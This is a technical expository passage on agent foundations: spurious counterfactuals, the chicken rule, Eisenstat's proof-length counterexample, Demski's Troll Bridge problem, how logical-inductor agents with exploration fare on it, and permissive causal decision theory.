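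An agent can also follow the rule without containing it explicitly. Benson-Tilsen considers agents that go through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and keep the first one that PA proves. Only orders that start with the highest possible payoff guarantee the best available result whatever the payoffs are. If PA proved that such an agent does not take some action, it would also prove, vacuously, that the action pays this maximum, and the agent would take it.

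Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. *But how do you avoid proving with certainty that p=1/2?*, an online discussion of such agents, raises another limitation. The rule was designed for a reasoner that proves every consequence of what it has proved. An agent that proves only some of these consequences might accept a spurious conditional without proving the intermediate step that should trigger the rule.

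Even an agent that finds every theorem faces a subtler problem. The chicken rule ensures that PA cannot refute any of the agent's actions, so for each action, PA has a model in which the agent takes it. If the agent doesn't actually take an action, however, the only models in which it does may be nonstandard ones where PA "proves" that the agent won't take the action and the agent therefore takes it. The agent's beliefs about the action then describe a world in which its own logic proves something false.

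### Eisenstat's counterexample

At a MIRI workshop, Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate real consequences from spurious ones: if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is what would really follow if φ were true. The idea is plausible for the choice between the $5 and the $10. Proving that taking the $10 yields 10 only requires reading the environment's program, whereas the spurious proof is longer because it reasons about the agent's own choice. The conjecture was informal and looked too simple to be right, but the participants could not refute it at first, and they nicknamed it the "trolljecture".

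Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. Action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Assuming that PA is consistent, one would expect action 1 to pay 10. But PA proves that it pays 0, and the argument can take the following form:

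1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. By its code, PA proves that action 1 pays 10.
2. PA can check that this proof exists, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, and hence that it gets 10.
3. The environment pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves Con(PA).
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent, so action 1 pays 0.

PA does not prove that action 1 yields 10. If it did, the agent would take action 1, and by the same argument PA would be inconsistent. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

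The proof that action 1 pays 0 is not spurious in the earlier sense, because it doesn't show that the agent avoids action 1. In nonstandard models where PA is inconsistent, the agent's search succeeds, and it takes action 1 and gets 0. So PA has a proof that action 1 pays 0 and no proof that it pays anything else. By the conjecture, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

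Eisenstat traces the error to the first line, an inference from the action back to the proof search that caused it. The inference is logically valid, but it runs against the direction of causation. To find what an action would bring about in a causal diagram, one cuts the links between the action and its causes, so that only its effects can change. Nobody has a good equivalent of this operation for mathematical facts.

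The counterexample works even when both proofs exist. Suppose the agent looks only at proofs of up to n symbols. PA can then prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10, because a computation of the agent's behavior shows that it takes action 2, which makes the conditional vacuously true. Any such proof must be longer than n symbols, since the agent would otherwise have found it and taken action 1. The misleading proof that action 1 pays 0 grows in length only like log n, so it is far shorter for large n.

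*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revised the idea by measuring the length of proofs from the contradictory assumptions that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. The proof that the agent gets 10 takes a few lines, while the proof that it gets 0 is longer because it needs Gödel's theorem. This gives the intended answer here, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to the revised conjecture too. A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, builds proof length into a variant of logical induction.

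### The troll under the bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* gives Eisenstat's results a story, which Demski thinks came from Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to get across a river. It can use a bridge or wade through the stream, which is less pleasant but safe. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The payoffs are:

- 10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent,
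- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, and
- 0 if the agent does not cross, which we can call staying.

The agent looks for the best payoff that it can prove. It goes through these steps in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If PA proves that crossing pays 10, cross.
2. If PA proves that staying pays 10, stay.
3. If PA proves that crossing pays 0, cross.
4. If PA proves that staying pays 0, stay.
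5. Otherwise, stay.

The search starts with the highest payoff, so the chicken rule is built in. If PA proved that the agent does not cross, it would also prove, vacuously, that crossing yields 10, and the agent would cross at step 1.

Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA proves D as follows.

| Line | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. PA proves D. | Assumption: this is the assumed proof |
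| 2. The agent crosses. | Assumption |
| 3. PA proves that crossing pays 10, or that crossing pays 0. | The agent's code, which lets it cross in no other case |
| 4. PA proves that the agent does not cross. | Lines 1 and 3, since no action has two different payoffs |
| 5. PA proves that the agent crosses. | The agent's code: by line 4, PA vacuously proves that crossing pays 10, and PA can verify that this triggers step 1 |
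| 6. PA is inconsistent. | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7. The agent gets −10. | The troll's rule, with lines 2 and 6 |
| 8. D | Lines 2 to 7, without assuming line 2 any longer |
| 9. If PA proves D, then D. | Lines 1 to 8, without assuming line 1 any longer |
| 10. D | Löb's theorem, applied to line 9 |

PA also proves that staying pays 0, directly from the list of payoffs. Unless PA really is inconsistent, the agent therefore stays.

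The order of the two assumptions matters. The logical version in *Troll Bridge* first assumes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that assumption. A reader objected that this is not valid in general. One can't infer A → B from A → (□B → B), for example when A is the sentence □B → B. The table avoids the gap by first assuming that the proof exists, as Demski's probabilistic version does.

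Readers of *pitfalls with proofs*, a 2022 retelling of the problem, raised a different objection, that the agent would have to assume its own consistency, which it cannot justify. An early wording of the post did make that assumption, and the passage was later rewritten. The derivation in the table obtains an inconsistency from lines 1 and 2 without assuming that PA is consistent.

Demski does not criticise this agent for staying, because it acts only on proofs and PA, which can't prove its own consistency, can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, which looks wrong because one would expect it to be unsure. It is certain because every model of PA in which it crosses is a model of ¬Con(PA), so supposing that it crosses has the same effect as supposing that PA is inconsistent.

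### An agent that weighs risks

An agent that can balance a small risk against a large reward ought to cross. In the probabilistic version, the agent has a probability distribution P that gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. Its rule has three parts:

- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(stay) = 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stay if there is a tie.

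The first two parts are again a chicken rule, and they also cover the cases where a conditional expectation would require dividing by zero. The troll now blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0.

Suppose PA proves that crossing has utility −10, and suppose the agent crosses. The agent crosses only if P(cross) = 0 or crossing has the higher expected utility. P respects PA's proofs, so if P(cross) is above 0, the expected utility of crossing is −10, less than the 0 for staying. The agent must therefore have crossed because P(cross) = 0, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does have utility −10. So if PA proves that crossing has utility −10, then it does, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing has utility −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing is therefore −10, and it stays.

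Suppose the agent gives probability 1% to a fault in its logic that would make P(cross) equal to 0. Weighing the risk would give crossing a value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. The agent arrives at −10 because of how it distributes its probability:

| | The agent crosses | The agent stays |
|---|---|---|
| P(cross) = 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| P(cross) > 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

P(cross) is in fact 0.01, so the second row describes the agent correctly, but the agent can't be certain of this. Conditioning on crossing leaves only the first row, where the bridge always blows up, so the 1% becomes 100%.

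The agent refuses to cross however small the loss or the risk. If the explosion had a utility of −0.000001, weighing the risk would give crossing a value of about 9.9. But the agent's expected utility conditional on crossing would be −0.000001, so it would stay. *pitfalls with proofs* considers the same loss with a one-in-a-million prior probability of an explosion, and the agent still refuses. For Demski, this makes the probabilistic case much more serious than the logical one. An agent that stayed because it thought its logic was probably inconsistent would at least be weighing the risk, but this one stays however confident it is that its logic is consistent.

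### Reasoners that find only some proofs

The agent described so far believes every theorem of PA, which no real agent could do. A reader of *Troll Bridge* suggested that a more realistic agent would escape the problem. It might use a rule of thumb that gives a 99% chance that crossing yields 10, and could cross on that basis without proving anything. Demski replied that even an uncertain reasoner accepts proofs, so once the agent sees the argument, it becomes certain of the conclusion and abandons its 99% estimate.

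The reader then found a gap in this reply. If line 1 means only that PA proves D, a bounded agent may not have found the proof, and it may cross because crossing still looks good. If line 1 means instead that the agent's own search finds a proof of D, the usual Löb's theorem does not apply, because a bounded search covers only finitely many proofs. Demski refers the reader to Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources. Demski concedes that the argument needs extra assumptions, since nothing guarantees that a bounded search will find the right proof. A bounded agent might therefore cross, but only because it has failed to find an argument it would accept.

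### The last clause and the tie-breaking rule

Another reader complained that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of what the agent does when its search finds nothing. If the agent crosses by default, crossing no longer shows that PA has proved anything, and line 3 of the proof fails.

For the five-step agent, the default makes no difference. PA proves that staying yields 0, so the agent always stops by step 4, and PA proves this too. The objection does affect agents with less thorough searches, and Demski answers it in two ways. First, an agent whose sensible behavior depends on its default action is worrying anyway, because its designer would need to know in advance which default is safe. Second, the troll can be changed so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default, since it punishes crossing for a dumb reason and what counts as dumb depends on the agent.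 Both ways of crossing then lead to an explosion, and the Löbian argument works again.

Demski admits that the second answer rules out one of his objections. With the modified troll, the explosion no longer implies that PA is inconsistent, so he can't object that the agent reasons as if it controlled PA. He can still object that a circular argument leads the agent to reject an action as a sign of its own insanity.

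How the agent breaks ties matters less. The probabilistic agent stays when its options are equally good, and Demski proposes that if it crossed instead, the troll could also punish crossing on a tie. That change to the troll may be unnecessary, because the proof begins by supposing that PA proves crossing yields −10. PA also proves that staying yields 0, so the options can't tie under that assumption.

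Adjusting the troll to suit the agent raises the question of how far the adjustments may go. One reader proposed a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses even though its logic proves that crossing yields −10. This troll defeats every agent. If the logic proves that crossing yields −10, the troll makes that true, so by Löb's theorem, the logic does prove it. Demski rejects this version because it assumes that a proof of "crossing implies −10" establishes what would happen if the agent crossed, which is the point in dispute. He would count a reason for crossing as dumb only if supporters of the decision theory being tested agree that it is. Supporters of proof-based decision theories agree that crossing because of an inconsistent logic is dumb.

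### The analogy with Smoking Lesion

Smoking Lesion is a standard test for theories of rational choice. A hidden lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking must decide whether to smoke. Under evidential decision theory, the right action is the one with the best conditional expectation. Smokers are more likely to have the lesion, so the theory seems to imply that this person should not smoke, although abstaining does not remove a lesion. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects count, so the person should smoke.

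Demski finds the same structure in the Troll Bridge problem, with an inconsistency as the hidden fault instead of a lesion. The inconsistency makes the agent cross and, through the troll, also causes the harm. In both cases the agent avoids an action because it would be a sign of the fault. Demski concludes that the proof-based agent is in effect an evidential one, since it evaluates an action by adding it to what it knows, as if it had observed the action, and seeing what follows.

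In a well-known reply to Smoking Lesion, defenders of evidential decision theory argue that if the lesion works by producing an urge to smoke, the smoker can notice the urge before deciding, so the decision adds no further evidence about the lesion. The agent at the bridge has no such evidence to notice before deciding. To rule out the fault beforehand, it would need to be certain that its logic is consistent, which that logic can't prove. Demski, who has defended evidential decision theory against similar criticisms, says that his defences fail against Troll Bridge, which he has come to think of as "the real smoking lesion".

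### Whether refusing is sane

A reader of *Troll Bridge* put the Löbian proof in plain words, which makes it sound more reasonable. The proof-based agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea. To do that, it would have to prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. If it crossed, it would therefore be inconsistent and the bridge would blow up, so it should not cross.

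Demski answered with an example from chess. Suppose a player sees that exposing her queen would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players expose their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves. She therefore expects to bungle them if she exposes her queen, so she plays something else. Demski objects that she can't judge a move to be foolish until she has worked out its consequences, and that she shouldn't assume she is a poor player when working them out.

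The reader objected that a player whose skill varies from day to day, and who has just made several bad moves, has good reason to avoid a line that needs precise play. Demski agreed, and conceded that the agent's reasoning would make sense if Troll Bridge were like that case. He still objected to a narrower pattern, in which the player's only reason for thinking a move foolish is that she expects to play badly after it, and she expects this because the move is foolish.

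Which of these patterns applies depends on the agent. For the proof-based agent, the defence seems strong. It never takes risks and can't prove the bridge safe, which gives a reason independent of the Löbian argument to think that it would cross only through a fault. Demski says he could see himself accepting this. The same defence doesn't apply to the probabilistic agent, which can take calculated risks and would be taking a good one in a crossing worth 9.8. Its only reason for thinking that it would never cross sensibly is the Löbian argument, which works because the agent accepts it.

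### Acting as if one controlled arithmetic

Demski also criticizes the agent for reasoning as if it could control whether PA is consistent. The agent concludes that if it crosses, PA is inconsistent, and it chooses an action partly on that basis, even though PA's consistency doesn't depend on anyone's actions.

Some defenders accept the description and see nothing wrong with it. One reader imagined the agent replying that if someone who reasons in PA saw a ball both stop and keep rolling, PA would be inconsistent, so in that sense the ball controls PA as much as the agent does. People dismiss the example only because they are sure it can't happen, the reply continues, and the agent isn't entitled to be sure. Demski answered that this confuses two kinds of doubt. PA proves that the ball does not both stop and keep rolling, so a reasoner who uses PA is certain of that. The reasoner is uncertain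 about a different sentence, which says that a proof of ⊥ exists.

He objected that the agent's certainty about the explosion is, in a sense, based only on itself, and that this reasoning leads to poor results. He did not claim that control over PA is absurd in itself. He has met supporters of proof-based decision theory who find it perfectly sensible for the agent to think that it controls PA's consistency, and who therefore call the problem unfair. He agrees with them that the verdict on their theory depends almost entirely on whether that belief is sensible.

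Another reader drew a distinction that partly resolves the dispute. Someone who has read the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. For this observer, "if it crosses, the bridge blows up" is a correct prediction, but it does not follow that the agent should use the same conditional to decide. The agent needs to know what crossing would cause, rather than what it would reveal about the agent's logic. If the agent gives a fault a probability of 1%, and crossing would not change whether the fault exists, the expected value of crossing is 9.8.

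An agent with this code never crosses without a fault, so defenders can still say that the 9.8 describes something impossible. But the $10 that the first agent didn't take was also impossible in this sense, and nobody thinks that agent chose well. In both problems, the agent's way of evaluating actions makes the better action impossible, and the agent then treats that impossibility as a reason against it.

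Dropping the chicken rule would block both versions of the Löbian proof, which depend on it, but would also allow the spurious proofs that the rule was meant to prevent. Demski considers these a much more common danger than trolls. The agent loses the $10 at the bridge if it keeps the rule, but without the rule it may lose $5 whenever it has to choose between two sums of money. Demski leaves open whether a better account of counterfactuals would remove both problems, or whether Troll Bridge is too hard and agents will have to accept the loss.

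## What an agent guided by a logical inductor does at the bridge

The agents that refused to cross the bridge faced it once, with no prior experience of it. An agent that faces the bridge repeatedly might learn that crossing is safe. A logical inductor seems well suited to this learning because its prices respond to observed results as well as to proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not make decisions, so a designer has to add a rule for choosing actions.

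### Conditional expectations and exploration

The usual agent faces one decision per round. On round n, it runs the market up to day n and uses the conditional prices to calculate its expected utility given each action. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, except that with a small probability ε it explores by picking an action at random. The deductive process releases the results of earlier rounds, so traders who predicted them well gain influence.

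Instead of flipping a coin, the agent can explore on round n exactly when a sentence Sₙ is true, where Sₙ is equivalent to "the price of Sₙ on day n is below ε". Sₙ is one of the market's liar sentences, so its price tends to ε, and no efficient trader can do much better than assign probability ε to the agent exploring.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant argues that the agent can go badly wrong without exploration. Suppose it can take $5 or $10 on each round and keeps what it takes. One trader starts with most of the market's money and uses conditional contracts, which lapse if their condition turns out false, to bet that taking the $5 pays 5 and taking the $10 pays nothing. The agent relies on the resulting prices and takes the $5. The contracts about the $5 were accurate and those about the $10 lapse, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same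 on the next round. The false belief about the $10 survives because, like a spurious proof, it leads the agent to avoid the action that would refute it.

If the agent explores, it sometimes takes the $10. The trader then pays out on its false contracts and eventually runs out of money. Garrabrant concludes that the agent comes to take the $10, and that the proportion of rounds on which it takes the $5 keeps returning to ε or less.

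A reader of the post suggested adding traders that would make the market give each action a probability of at least ε, without the agent having to take it. This would keep the conditional expectations defined by avoiding division by zero. But as someone pointed out in reply, the misleading trader loses money only if the condition of its contract comes true. Exploration therefore keeps the probability of every action above zero and also tests each action's estimated value against what happens when the agent takes it.

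Exploration also means that an agent that makes many decisions will sooner or later take a disastrous action. Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that the agent can now take the same action either by choice or by exploring, and the consequences may differ. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The opponent can't foresee the agent's exploratory defections, so the agent gains from them and learns to defect all the time. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too.

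Replacing the random choice with a rule such as "take any action whose probability falls below ε" can harm the agent when its predictor is perfect. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. If the agent saw a full box infinitely often, it would become almost certain that it takes only the large box when it is full. The rule would then make it take both, so the predictor would leave the large box empty. The agent therefore sees a full box only finitely many times.

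### Newcomb's problem on every round

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot see what the large box holds. Suppose the predictor is no more powerful than the agent and uses the same market. Let q be the market's probability on day n that the agent will take only the large box. The predictor makes the large box worth 10q on average, and the small box is worth 1. If we subtract 1 from every payoff to keep the numbers simple, the agent gets 10q − 1 on average for taking only the large box and 10q for taking both.

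An agent that uses conditional expectations converges to taking both boxes on every round when it is not exploring, even though taking only the large box looks like evidence of a high q. Conditioning on the agent's action barely changes the market's estimate of q, because q is one of the market's own current prices, and by the introspection theorem its estimates of these become almost exact. The conditional expectations therefore approach 10q − 1 for taking only the large box and 10q for taking both, with exploration keeping both well defined. Taking both is better by 1 whatever q is.

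The agent does poorly as a result. If ε is 0.02 and the agent picks each action half the time when it explores, q falls to about 0.01 and the agent gets about 0.1 per round. An agent that took only the large box whenever it wasn't exploring would have a q of about 0.99 and get about 8.9 per round.

Garrabrant describes the same failure in a variant of the choice between $5 and $10, where the agent gets a much larger reward for being expected to take the $5. The market's expectation is the same whether the agent then takes the $5 or the $10 when it explores, so the agent learns that the $10 is better, takes it, and misses the larger reward.

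The result depends on the predictor having no more information than the market. A perfect predictor would also predict the exploratory choices correctly. Taking only the large box would then yield 9 and taking both would yield 0, so the agent would learn to take only the large box.

Philosophers have discussed a similar effect of self-knowledge in single decisions, as in the reply to Smoking Lesion that appeals to the smoker's urge. Using models of deliberation, Simon Huttegger argues that introspection can also break the correlation between the act and the prediction in Newcomb's problem, in some cases though not all, so that evidential decision theory agrees with causal decision theory. With a logical inductor, the agreement follows from a theorem about how accurately the market estimates its own prices, without a separate assumption about how the agent deliberates.

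### A troll that punishes exploration

For an agent that explores, *Troll Bridge* has the troll blow up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent. Exploring counts as another dumb reason to cross. Demski sees exploration as related to the chicken rule. A chicken rule that covers every action with probability below ε, and not only those with probability 0, already works much like random exploration.

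At this bridge, experience can support either policy. Let ε be 0.02 again, and let the payoffs be 10 for a safe crossing, −10 for an explosion and 0 for staying.

| What the agent does when it is not exploring | Crossings by choice | Crossings by exploration | Average payoff of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It crosses | 98% of rounds | 1% of rounds | about 9.8 |
| It stays | none | 1% of rounds | −10 |

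An agent that learns only from its payoffs and does no logical reasoning can end up in either row. If it expects crossing to go well at first, it crosses and keeps getting good results. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring, and the bridge explodes every time. Demski does not count the second case as a true Troll Bridge problem, because the outcome depends on the agent's initial beliefs and it is not irrational to avoid an action that has gone wrong on every trial.

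*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), also by Demski, considers a harsher troll that blows up the bridge unless the agent already has a record of safe crossings. No agent can build such a record, so no initial belief helps. The agent therefore makes no avoidable mistake here, unlike in the original problem, where it could simply cross safely.

An agent that accepts PA's proofs and also explores has this problem. Suppose PA proves that crossing on some round pays −10, and the agent crosses anyway. It knows that staying pays 0, which is better, so it did not choose to cross. Either it was exploring or its logic is inconsistent, and in both cases the troll blows up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing pays −10 without the assumption. A record of a thousand safe crossings does not affect this argument,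 because the agent assigns probability 1 to theorems.

Demski claims in *Troll Bridge* that an agent guided by a logical inductor also eventually stops crossing. It might cross for a long time, collecting 10 on each round and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, before it finds the Löbian proof. Demski describes this case as more complicated and omits the proof of this claim.

### The sketch of a proof, and a doubt about it

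Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives a sketch for a close variant. The agent uses the prices of an early day m (about log n, for example) to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the prices of day n as input and outputs an action. Exploration works as before, but the agent now gets 5 for staying, 10 for crossing safely and 0 for an explosion. Let Bₙ be the sentence "if the agent crosses on round n, it gets 0".

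1. Suppose that the deductive process has released a proof of Bₙ by day m.
2. If n is large enough, the market on day m respects this proof, so the agent chooses a policy that stays.
3. If the agent crosses on round n anyway, it is exploring, and it gets 0. So Bₙ is true.
4. For every large enough n, therefore, if the process has released a proof of Bₙ by day m, then Bₙ is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, Bₙ is true for every large enough n. The market can work this out, so from some round onward the agent crosses only when it explores.

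Choosing the policy from the prices on an earlier day m does not help, because m eventually reaches a day on which the market's prices reflect the argument, however slowly m grows.

Demski warned that he had not checked the sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano did not believe it. Christiano thought the phrase "large enough" needed great care in a proof that uses Löb's theorem. His test case was a trader that starts with 90% of the market's wealth and trades aggressively to make the agent cross. If the process released a proof of Bₙ, that trader might still have enough wealth to keep the value of crossing high, in which case line 2 would fail.

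Demski replied that the answer depends on how the market treats proofs. In a variant of logical induction where the price of a sentence jumps to $1 as soon as the process releases it, the rich trader would be powerless and line 2 would hold. He expected much the same of the ordinary market, where the price of a proved sentence approaches $1 quickly but not immediately, though he could see how this difference might block the proof.

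The jumping variant may help with another problem, the choice between $5 and $10. A reader of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* observed that a market which gives proved sentences probability 1 and respects "and", "or" and "not" would solve that problem, because PA proves what each action pays. If Demski is right, the change that protects the agent from the misleading trader in that problem would make it fail at the bridge.

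### How a small trader can overrule a rich one

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) takes up Christiano's test case, with payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying. The paper agrees that the jumping variant probably ends up refusing to cross. The ordinary market also appears vulnerable, because of an unexpected gap in how its budgets work.

In the standard construction, a trader's budget limits only orders that could lose too much in some plausible world. Once the deductive process has released a sentence, buying it below $1 carries no such risk, so the budget does not limit the order. A trader with a budget of $1 can wait for a proof to appear, write down the largest number it can, and buy that many shares. That number grows double-exponentially with the day, so the order is soon far larger than anything a rich opponent can afford.

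If the process released a proof that crossing on round n destroys the bridge, a small trader could drive the value the inductor assigns to crossing down to almost 0. The agent would then cross on that round only to explore, and if it did, the bridge would explode. The Löbian argument needs this step, which shows that if the claim is provable, it is true.

The same gap undermines Garrabrant's example without exploration. He assumed that no other trader had enough wealth to correct the misleading contracts about the $10. But if the process releases a proof that taking the $10 pays 10, a trader needs very little wealth to correct them. *Passing Troll Bridge* therefore rejects Garrabrant's argument and conjectures that the right order of proofs could make any logical inductor settle on either sum.

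### Capping the orders

The proposed repair limits the number of shares a trader can trade in a day, even when it runs no risk. The limit is the trader's score, which is its budget plus its gains, or minus its losses, so far in the worst plausible world. For example, a trader with a budget of $15 and gains of $5 in that world has a score of 20. If it orders 500 shares, the market scales the order down to 20, even if the sentence is already proved.

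The market's prices now take longer to reflect a proof, and some efficient traders can exploit the delay. Suppose that the price of a proved sentence on day n is 1 − 1/n². A trader that buys 2ⁿ shares every day gains 2ⁿ/n² dollars on day n, so its total profit grows without bound. A capped trader that spends its whole score on these shares multiplies the score by only 1 + 1/n² on day n, so the score never grows fourfold. The capped traders who set the prices cannot raise the price fast enough, and the market fails the logical induction criterion, which also covers uncapped traders.

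Its author nevertheless says every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds for the capped market. The capped market is still safe against traders whose orders never exceed their lowest possible wealth plus a constant. Nearly all the traders in the published proofs already trade this cautiously, because their designers had to keep them from going too far into debt. The author says the remaining traders can be redesigned to trade at most one share a day. The argument is plausible, but the post gives it in one paragraph and does not include the revised proofs.

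### The enforcer and its opponents

The designer then adds a trader called the enforcer, with a budget of X dollars. It buys contracts that pay $1 if the agent crosses and the bridge holds, pay nothing if the bridge explodes, and lapse if the agent stays. The enforcer starts buying when the price falls below 51 cents and has committed all its money by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. As long as it has money left, the expected utility of crossing stays above 0.505.

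The market also learns the value of staying, because the agent sometimes stays when it explores. From some day onward, the market's estimate of this value is within 0.005 of 0.5. The enforcer does nothing until after that day. Once it is active, crossing always has the higher value, and the agent crosses on every round except when exploration makes it stay.

The other traders can prevent this only by selling more than the enforcer can buy, which would push the price below 50.5 cents. To do so, they need a higher score than the enforcer's. The standard construction merges these traders into one, so they can be treated as a single opponent. The market sets prices at which purchases and sales nearly balance, so the opponent sells one contract for every contract the enforcer buys. The weights and budgets of the merged traders limit the opponent's starting score to at most 7, and the score falls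 by a dollar for each dollar the enforcer securely gains.

The table shows how one contract, sold at 51 cents, changes each side's score compared with the time before the sale.

| Event | Enforcer | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| The process has not yet released the result | −$0.51 | −$0.49 |
| The agent crosses by choice | +$0.49 | −$0.49 |
| The agent crosses by exploring | −$0.51 | +$0.51 |
| The agent stays by exploring | 0 | 0 |

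While the enforcer is in control and ε is 0.02, the agent crosses by choice on 98% of rounds and by exploring on 1%. The enforcer therefore gains at least 47 cents per contract on average, and the opponent loses the same amount.

Suppose that X is 100, the opponent has a score of 7, and each result arrives before the next round. Selling seven contracts lowers the opponent's score to about 3.6 if the bridge holds and raises it to about 10.6 if the bridge explodes. Even if the opponent bets everything each time, it needs five explosions in a row to overtake the enforcer. About one crossing in 99 is exploratory, so the chance of such a run is roughly one in ten billion. The opponent can try again after a safe crossing, but each one halves its score if it bets everything.

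This also means that PA can no longer show that a proof of the explosion would cause the explosion, which is the step the Löbian argument needs. If the process released a proof that crossing on some round destroys the bridge, the capped traders could lack the resources to make the agent believe it. The agent would then cross by choice and the bridge would hold, so the proof would be wrong, and a sound theory contains no such proof.

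### What the successful crossing assumes

The contest resembles gambler's ruin, a problem in probability theory in which a gambler who keeps playing an unfavourable game eventually goes broke. *Passing Troll Bridge* needs a related result, that such a gambler has very little chance of ever matching the wealth of a sufficiently richer opponent, whatever strategy the gambler follows. The paper expresses extreme confidence in this result but does not prove it. The argument also treats exploration as truly random, although the agent's exploration may be a deterministic computation that the market can't predict. For simplicity, it assumes that the market gets no information about a round's payoff until the process releases the result.

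The order in which results are reported also matters, because a deductive process could report the explosions promptly and hold back most of the safe crossings for a very long time. The enforcer would then keep losing on the settled contracts, and its opponent could overtake it. The argument therefore requires that exploratory crossings make up at most a fraction ε/2 of the reported results. A designer can arrange this by letting the agent observe its payoff directly after each round.

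The choice of the enforcer is harder to defend. Someone has to decide in advance that the market should favour crossing, give the enforcer a large enough budget, and activate it late enough, although the convergence theorems do not say how late that is. The enforcer does not force the agent across a bridge that is dangerous, because it would lose money on every crossing and eventually run out. But an agent that faced many different problems would need a suitable trader for each, and the construction gives no way to find them. The post calls the solution "horribly hacky", and its author expects the right one not to need exploration.

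Demski raises a more general objection in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. The agent crosses because its beliefs follow proofs only loosely, which he finds "worryingly unprincipled". A market that lets traders profit from proved sentences has mispriced them, and by every principle of good prediction it should correct those prices. Doing so would improve the agent's beliefs but make its decisions at the bridge much worse. Demski wants an agent that gives every proved sentence probability 1 and still crosses.

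## Evaluating actions without conditioning on them

An agent can give every proved sentence probability 1 and still cross the bridge if those probabilities don't determine how it rates its actions. The agents described so far rated crossing by adding "I cross" to their beliefs and seeing what followed. Suppose an agent instead keeps a separate counterfactual estimate of the utility each action would bring, and takes the action with the highest estimate. If PA proved "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", the agent would accept the sentence, but its estimate for crossing could stay at 10.

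The Löbian argument then fails at the step from the assumption that PA proves crossing yields −10 to the conclusion that the agent would cross only through a fault. That step relies on the agent rating crossing below staying, but an agent with separate estimates might rate crossing higher and cross for that reason. The troll would then not blow up the bridge, so a proof of the explosion would no longer cause it.

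### An estimate that ignores a proof

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski illustrates this with an agent whose estimates happen to be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses for a reason other than these estimates.

| | What happens | What would happen if PA proved "cross implies −10" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cross implies −10" | 0 | 1 |
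| Conditional expectation of crossing | 10 | −10 |
| Counterfactual estimate for crossing | 10 | 10 |
| Counterfactual estimate for staying | 0 | 0 |
| The agent's action | it crosses | it crosses |
| The bridge | holds | holds |
| Payoff | 10 | 10 |

The last column can describe a real case only if PA is inconsistent. PA can prove from a run of the agent's code that the agent crosses and gets 10, which contradicts the supposed proof. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists, and the conditional expectation can also be 10. The two numbers differ only under a false supposition, but that difference blocks the Löbian argument.

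The example also works with the original troll, which destroys the bridge if PA is inconsistent. With this troll, PA can't prove the outcome of crossing. If the agent assigns a 1% probability to inconsistency, its conditional expectation for crossing is 9.8, the same as in the earlier risk calculation.

However, someone had to write the 10 into the agent by hand. A reader of the post objected that an unrevisable belief about one bridge doesn't explain how to think about counterfactuals. Demski offers this agent only as a proof of concept, and the rest of his proposal is about where such estimates could come from.

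### Estimates as subjective quantities

Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory, broadly defined to allow any notion of counterfactual. Demski resisted for a long time because nobody could say which counterfactuals about mathematical facts were correct, but he came to think the argument didn't require settling that. The founders of probability theory left people's degrees of belief largely open and asked which combinations were incoherent. They would have got nowhere if they had first tried to find the objectively correct probability of everything. One could treat counterfactual estimates the way they treated degrees of belief.

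Demski calls the most liberal version permissive causal decision theory. Its language has a sentence C(A | B), meaning that A would be true if B were, and one axiom:

if C(A | B) and B are both true, then A is true.

Suppose the agent believes that it would get 10 if it crossed. If it crosses and gets −10, the axiom implies that this belief was false. If it stays, the axiom allows almost any belief about what it would have got by crossing. When the agent is certain that B is false, a conditional expectation would require dividing by zero, but C(A | B) is still defined, so the agent doesn't need a chicken rule.

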